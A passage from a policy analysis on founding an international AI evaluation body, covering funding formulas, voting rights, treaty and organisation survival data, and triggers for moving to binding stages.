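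Intelsat's interim agreement is a safer model for an evaluator than its voting formula. Intelsat's members were its customers, so it was reasonable to give heavier users more votes. If an evaluator based votes on each country's share of the AI industry, the countries whose companies it tested would control it.

Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States had reason to trade later influence for early control. Forethought notes that the United States might refuse this bargain for AI if it expected its lead to grow. But its allies now have more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC provide parts of the chip supply chain that the United States can't currently replace. The Europeans negotiated with Washington as a bloc in the 1960s to strengthen their position, and middle powers could do the same.

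Members should ask for a fixed end date for any special voting rights. Intelsat's interim agreements lasted more than eight years, which would be far too long for an AI evaluator whose first rules suited one country. The founders could have these rights expire after three years unless two thirds of members, each with one vote, renewed them.

### What each way of paying does to independence

An evaluator could raise an annual budget of $100 million in several ways. The first row of the table applies the UN's scale of contributions for 2025–2027, which is based mainly on national income but caps the richest country's share and gives poor countries a discount.

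| Formula | Payments towards $100 million | Largest risk from one payer leaving |
|---|---|---|
| National income, all UN members | United States $22 million, China $20 million, Britain $4 million, poorest states $1,000 each | About a fifth of the budget |
| Equal shares, ten members | $10 million each | A tenth |
| Voluntary gifts | Whatever each donor chooses | Possibly most of the budget |
| Fees, five developers | $20 million each on average | A fifth on average |

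Payments based on income are predictable and let poor countries join cheaply. Members that pay more need not have more influence. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on its council. However, income-based payments can leave an organisation dependent on a few rich members. The United States provided 22% of UNESCO's regular budget until 2011, when it stopped paying after members admitted Palestine. If every country except the United States and China joined the evaluator, Britain's payment would rise from about $4 million to $6.9 million.

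If every member pays an equal share, none has a special claim to control the work. But a country such as Kenya would be unlikely to pay $10 million a year, so the founders would have to exclude poorer countries or shrink the budget to suit them. Equal shares therefore work best for a small basic fee, with another source paying for most of the tests.

Voluntary gifts can start the work quickly. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, and EconoTimes reports that Britain's latest budget included £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. Donors can also use gifts to set priorities. Voluntary contributions provide most of the World Health Organization's money, and donors reserve much of it for particular programmes. An evaluator could accept such conditions on gifts for equipment or training, but not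 on gifts for tests.

Industry fees would make the companies that create the work pay for it. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from such fees and can still reject a medicine, partly because companies need its approval process to sell many new medicines across the EU. Companies would not need a voluntary evaluator in this way, so they could stop paying if they disliked a report. Prepaid dues would only delay this problem. It would be safer for each member state to charge its developers a compulsory levy and pass the money on, although a government could still withhold the money.

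Income-based payments should therefore cover the staff and the basic programme of tests, with no member contributing more than perhaps 20%. Levies could pay for extra evaluations when developers release more models. The founders should build a reserve equal to the largest member's annual payment, which would be $20 million on this budget. If that member stopped paying because of an unwelcome result, the evaluator would then have a year to replace the money.

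## Whether small beginnings grow into binding institutions

Most plans for an international evaluator start with something modest, such as a network, a pilot project or a voluntary standard, and expect a stronger body to follow. If that expectation is wrong, founders who accept weak powers or unequal voting power as a temporary measure may be stuck with them. Political scientists have given good reasons why a small start can help, but their counts of failed treaties and organisations are less encouraging.

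### Why a small start might help

In 1998 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a group should begin with the states keenest on cooperation and admit the others in sequence, because it would then end up with deeper commitments than a group that began with everyone. Gilligan (2004) illustrates the argument with the six countries that signed the Treaty of Rome. They agreed on more integration than they could have if less willing states had taken part.

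Suppose five countries are negotiating how many days before release a developer must give evaluators its model. They want 30, 25, 20, 10 and 5 days. If all five must agree, they will probably settle on about 5. If the first three start alone, they can settle on 20. The fourth country may later decide that joining at 20 days is better than staying out, for instance because members share their findings. Once it has joined, any founder can block a cut to the 20 days, because changes require consensus.

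Expanding from a small group takes patience and something that outsiders want. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the six founding members of the European Economic Community only in 1973, almost sixteen years after the Treaty of Rome. Starting small also suits AI less well than pollution. Countries that agree to cut pollution reduce their own emissions even if others stay out. But if the willing countries have no frontier developers, an agreement among them on access gives evaluators almost nothing to test before release.

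Gilligan argues that a larger group need not make weaker commitments if its members can set their policies at different levels. Later comparisons of many treaties found little sign that larger groups start with weaker commitments. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* examines instead whether cooperation slows as a group grows. Its case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members decide by consensus.

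The first GATT round, in 1947, took 23 countries about seven months. The Uruguay Round had 123 participants by its end in 1994 and took more than seven years. Growth in membership can't explain all of the difference, since the later talks also covered much harder subjects than tariffs. Still, an evaluator that expects to grow should avoid requiring consensus for routine decisions. It could also offer two levels of membership, one for countries that only share methods and another for those that promise access to models.

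In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal considered the related question of how binding the first agreement should be. They rate international law by how strongly it obliges states, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a third party to interpret and apply it. Hard law rates highly on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one. By this measure the Network's mission statement is about as soft as an agreement can be. The WAICO agreement binds its members but is vague about what they must do.

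Shaffer and Pollack (2010, *Hard vs. Soft Law*) summarise the advantages of both kinds of law. Soft law is easier to negotiate and to change as states learn, and it infringes less on sovereignty. Hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences, so it suits cases where cooperation is valuable and cheating is tempting. An evaluator's test methods will keep changing, which favours soft law, but a government may be tempted to withdraw access just before an embarrassing result. Founders could therefore leave the methods voluntary and focus on a short binding agreement about access and confidentiality.

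Abbott and Snidal also described ways a weak agreement can become a strong one. States can sign a general framework and add detail later, start with a few members and add more, or begin with a voluntary agreement and later make it binding. They wrote that soft law is sometimes a "way station to harder legalization" but is often preferable on its own terms.

### How a first stage can become the last

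The GATT grew into a stronger institution, but this took 47 years. Governments began applying it provisionally in January 1948 and expected an International Trade Organization to take it over. The US Congress never approved that organisation, so the provisional arrangement lasted until the WTO replaced it in 1995. The WTO's rules removed a losing country's power under the GATT to block a ruling by itself. The US partly undid this change by vetoing new appeal judges, which left the WTO's appeals body unable to work from 2019 and gave losing countries a way to stall again.

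The GATT's provisional terms also let members keep some older laws that broke its rules, and the industries those laws protected had a strong incentive to defend them. An AI evaluator could face the same problem if the first companies to join helped write tests that suited their own models, or if the first host country got a veto.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) reviews several theories that predict early rules will persist. States may keep a mediocre institution because negotiating a new one takes a lot of effort, and because governments and companies have already adapted to the old one. An organisation's staff may look for new tasks when the original one is finished. These tendencies would help a small evaluator survive, but they would also preserve its mistakes.

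A first stage can also reduce the pressure for a second. A government facing demands for a testing law can point to the White House accord, and its critics then have to show that the accord has failed. The test-ban commission may have a milder version of this problem. Countries already receive its monitoring data, so they have one less reason to ratify the treaty, although their nuclear weapons policies probably affect that decision much more.

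Some organisations neither grow nor close. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, citing the political scientist Julia Gray, gives the example of the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed only in 2012. Gray calls inactive organisations "zombies", and found in 2018 that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning.

Relations between powerful states affect which of these outcomes is likely. Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to build on each other when powerful states agree. When those states disagree about who gains, each promotes rules in the forum that favours it and uses them to undermine its rivals' rules. China could do this through WAICO and the United States through the forum OpenAI has proposed, leaving developers with two rival sets of test standards.

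Voluntary standards can also become harder to agree on once they have legal consequences. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, writes food standards that countries once treated mostly as advice. In January 1995 the WTO's rules gave those standards weight in trade disputes. That July the commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The Network's members might start fighting over the wording of their testing guides if a large market made compliance a condition of entry.

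### How often treaties achieve their aims

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined decades of research on whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, but only 82 gave enough detail to pool their results statistically in a meta-analysis. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do international treaties work*, a Nautilus interview about the research.

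Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* found that treaties consistently achieved their aims in only one of six policy areas, trade and finance. The other five were the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime matters and security. It also found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies, was the only design choice with the potential to improve results. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness.

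That last finding is a concern for an evaluator, whose main product is information. If publishing a bad result changes nothing, better tests will not help much. But a treaty's transparency rules often rely on states to report on themselves, whereas an evaluator would measure the models directly. Its reports might also have consequences outside the treaty, such as a government refusing to buy a model. The study supports attaching consequences to results more than it supports giving up on measurement.

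The meta-analysis covers only 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers did not choose them at random. Researchers also can't easily know what would have happened without a treaty. If a treaty changes behaviour in countries that never joined, comparing members with non-members will understate its effect. If only states that already behave well join, the comparison will overstate it. An average can also hide individual successes, so the result is a warning about what to expect by default, but it can't predict how a particular AI treaty would perform.

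### How many international organisations have died

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni collected data on 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average.

Of the organisations that died, about 22% did so within ten years of founding and 51% within twenty. The 47 that died within ten years were only about 8% of all 561 organisations, so a new organisation's chance of surviving its first decade was quite good.

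When an organisation ended, its work sometimes continued. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations that ended, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing one. States dissolved 58 outright, and 48 ended through inactivity. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

The risk of an organisation ending varied with its purpose. In a statistical model that counts replaced and merged organisations as survivors, technical and scientific bodies had about half the risk that economic ones had, while security organisations had about 80% more risk than economic ones. An evaluator that compares test methods would resemble the technical and scientific bodies, and one that polices limits on training would be closer to the security organisations.

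Organisations with more members also tended to last longer. This need not conflict with the advice to start small, since an organisation can last a long time without deep cooperation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also cautions that size may partly result from success, because successful organisations may attract members. Fourteen organisations that survived the First World War still existed in 2015, and the war's survivors had grown from an average of 18 members in 1914 to 125. The long-lived organisations include the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and the Universal Postal Union, which both started with technical work of obvious practical value.

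The data leave out some of the options that founders of an AI body are considering, namely informal groups such as the Network and bodies that existing organisations create, such as a programme inside the OECD. Earlier research on the years 1981 to 1992 found that bodies created by existing organisations died at a significantly higher rate than organisations that states founded directly. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and finds that major organisations die at a much lower rate than minor ones.

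### The problem with learning from survivors

People who design AI institutions mostly study famous organisations that still exist. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticises research on NATO for the same habit, since it rarely compares the alliance with others that dissolved. Surviving organisations may share a feature, but researchers need to compare them with those that dissolved to learn whether those had it too.

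Suppose 100 bodies start as small technical networks and 10 of them later gain binding powers. Although the other 90 never do, someone who studied only those 10 would find that every one began small, and might recommend a small start.

Such research can miss cases like the International Computation Centre in Rome, a shared computing laboratory from CERN's early years. States signed a convention to create it under UNESCO's auspices in 1951, a year after UNESCO adopted the resolution that led to CERN. The convention took about ten years to collect enough ratifications, and by then computers had spread and governments had less need to share one. The centre later became an organisation that advised governments on computing, which closed in 1988. It had the same sponsor as CERN and seemed to have as good a reason to exist, but proposals for a "CERN for AI" rarely mention it.

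Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data only partly solve this problem, because they start at an organisation's founding and leave out proposals that never got that far. The failure rate for proposals must therefore be higher than 39%.

The precedents in this table are nearly all survivors.

| Precedent | First technical cooperation | Legal founding | Start of operations | Binding powers over states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
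| CERN | 1952, joint design groups | 1954 | 1957, first accelerator | Members owe contributions |
| EMBL | 1964, scientists' association | 1974 | 1978, main laboratory opened | Members owe contributions |
| SKA telescope | 1997, joint studies | 2011 as a company, 2021 by treaty | Construction began in 2021 | Members owe contributions |
| Intelsat | 1962, satellite experiments | 1964 interim, 1973 permanent | 1965, first satellite | Members owed investment |
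| ICH | 1990, expert groups | 2015 | 1990s, first guidelines | None |
| IAEA | 1955, UN scientific conference | 1957 | 1961, first inspection rules | Inspections under a separate treaty from 1970 |
| Test-ban organisation | 1976, expert group | 1996, preparatory commission | About 2000, data sent to members | None until the treaty enters into force |

The first five gained members, equipment or guidelines, but never the power to inspect a state, which they did not need. Only the IAEA's authority over states grew substantially, mainly because governments feared that more countries would get nuclear weapons, not because of the agency's technical success. The test-ban scientists had a largely proven system by 1996 but still could not make reluctant states ratify the treaty. A good technical start can produce a working organisation, but binding powers have depended on governments wanting them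 for other reasons.

### What would trigger the next stage

A staged plan is more believable if it says what will trigger the next stage. Scholefield and colleagues review plans that rely on the computing power used in training. The thresholds they found for regulating a model range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some plans add further thresholds. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could develop models using more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

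| Trigger | Proposal | First stage | Next stage | Who decides that it has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Companies' timetable under the White House accord | Internal teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Nobody needs to, but lateness has no penalty |
| A proven test protocol | Hassabis's standards body | Voluntary submission of models | Compulsory testing for the American market | Not specified |
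| A capability threshold | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Common standards and verification | A meeting of states | Not specified |
| A number of ratifications | WAICO | A signed agreement | The organisation starts | Any three states that ratify |
| Computing power | Bilge's draft treaty | Regulated development by companies | Development only in a joint laboratory, then a ban | Whoever measures the training run |
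| None fixed | Two-stage version of the Manchester Compact | Technical standards | A formal agreement on regulation | G20 members |

A date is the clearest trigger, but it arrives whether or not anyone is ready. A required number of ratifications measures political support but is unrelated to what models can do. Computing power is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it needs regular revision. Scholefield and colleagues report that one proposal would have states meet at least yearly to revise its threshold, while other researchers suggest doing so as often as every couple of months.

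If the second stage must wait for a proven test protocol, opponents could use that condition to delay it indefinitely. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. If "proven" meant that a test never missed a danger, the second stage would never begin. Founders could set a lower bar in advance, such as consistent results from three institutes on the same five models and no serious fault found in a later check by outside experts.

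Capability thresholds are closest to the actual concern, but people will dispute what a result means. A model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be persuasive but slow, so a quicker test would have to give the first warning.

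Scher and colleagues also propose moving in stages towards a final agreement that would halt the development of more dangerous AI. In their case the obstacle is a lack of political will, which a technical trigger cannot create. A trigger can still make a government's refusal to act more visible, because a government that promised to act at a certain result has to explain why it did not.

### AI progress during a typical founding

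METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involve software.

CERN took 51 months from the UNESCO resolution to the entry into force of its convention. At METR's rate, that would span about 14 doublings:

51 / 3.6 ≈ 14.2

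2^14.2 ≈ 18,000

The IAEA's statute entered into force nearly 44 months after Eisenhower's speech, a period of about 12 doublings. Public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in METR's latest tests. Multiplying that by 18,000 gives almost 500,000 hours, or roughly 250 years of full-time work for one person.

This is not a forecast of AI in 2031, because the trend comes from a few years of data and a small change in the rate has a large effect over 51 months. With the doubling time of 4.7 months that the British institute estimated for cyber tasks in February, the increase would be about 1,800-fold, a tenth as much. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress, while AI that does more AI research could speed it up. A 250-year task also has no clear meaning, because nobody can time a person doing it, and projects of that size usually depend on many people and on events outside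 a computer.

The calculation does show that a body founded at CERN's pace would open in a very different world from the one its founders negotiated in. They therefore need to set triggers early enough. Suppose a stage takes *t* months to organise after its trigger, and abilities double every *d* months. To be ready when models reach level *L*, the founders should set the trigger at:

*L* / 2^(*t*/*d*)

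Suppose inspectors need 12 months to prepare and should be ready when models can complete 1,000-hour tasks. They should then start preparing when models can complete tasks of about 100 hours if task length doubles every 3.6 months, or about 170 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. Starting late is worse than starting early here, so the lower trigger would be sensible.

### Shortening the wait

Provisional application saves the most time, and it can have legal force. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but had agreed to apply it provisionally. On that basis, an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia in 2014 to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Governments may now be more careful about agreeing to provisional application. An AI treaty could limit it to a few duties that need no new national law, such as reporting incidents and granting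 visas to testers.

A preparatory commission can make good use of the wait before a treaty enters into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, a wait about as long as CERN's. During those years, a commission in The Hague wrote procedures and trained inspectors, who began work within weeks of the treaty's entry into force. That treaty needed ratification by any 65 states. The test-ban treaty needs ratification by 44 particular states, so its commission has been just as busy for 30 years without getting the power to inspect.

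Sunset clauses, which end an arrangement on a fixed date unless members renew it, can stop a temporary bargain from becoming permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar provision, which required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they made it permanent, and states without nuclear weapons used the occasion to win a promise that negotiators would complete a test-ban treaty by 1996, which they did.

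The renewal date matters less than what happens if members cannot agree on renewal. If the evaluator closes, its opponents only have to wait. Letting the founders' special voting rights lapse while the evaluator continues would instead give the countries that benefit from those rights a reason to negotiate.

Pre-agreed triggers could save the months that governments would otherwise spend deciding whether to meet. The founding text should name the tests, who runs them, how quickly members must respond, and what happens if they don't. It should use several tests, because models can suddenly solve a single one, as happened with Zero Energy. An independent evaluator should also be able to start the process without the developer's figures.

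The first consequence should be small enough for governments to accept in advance, such as a meeting within 14 days and extra access for testers. Governments are more likely to keep a promise to meet and look at evidence than a promise to halt an industry. They would still have to decide on anything stronger at the time, but they would have the evidence and an organisation ready to carry out the decision.
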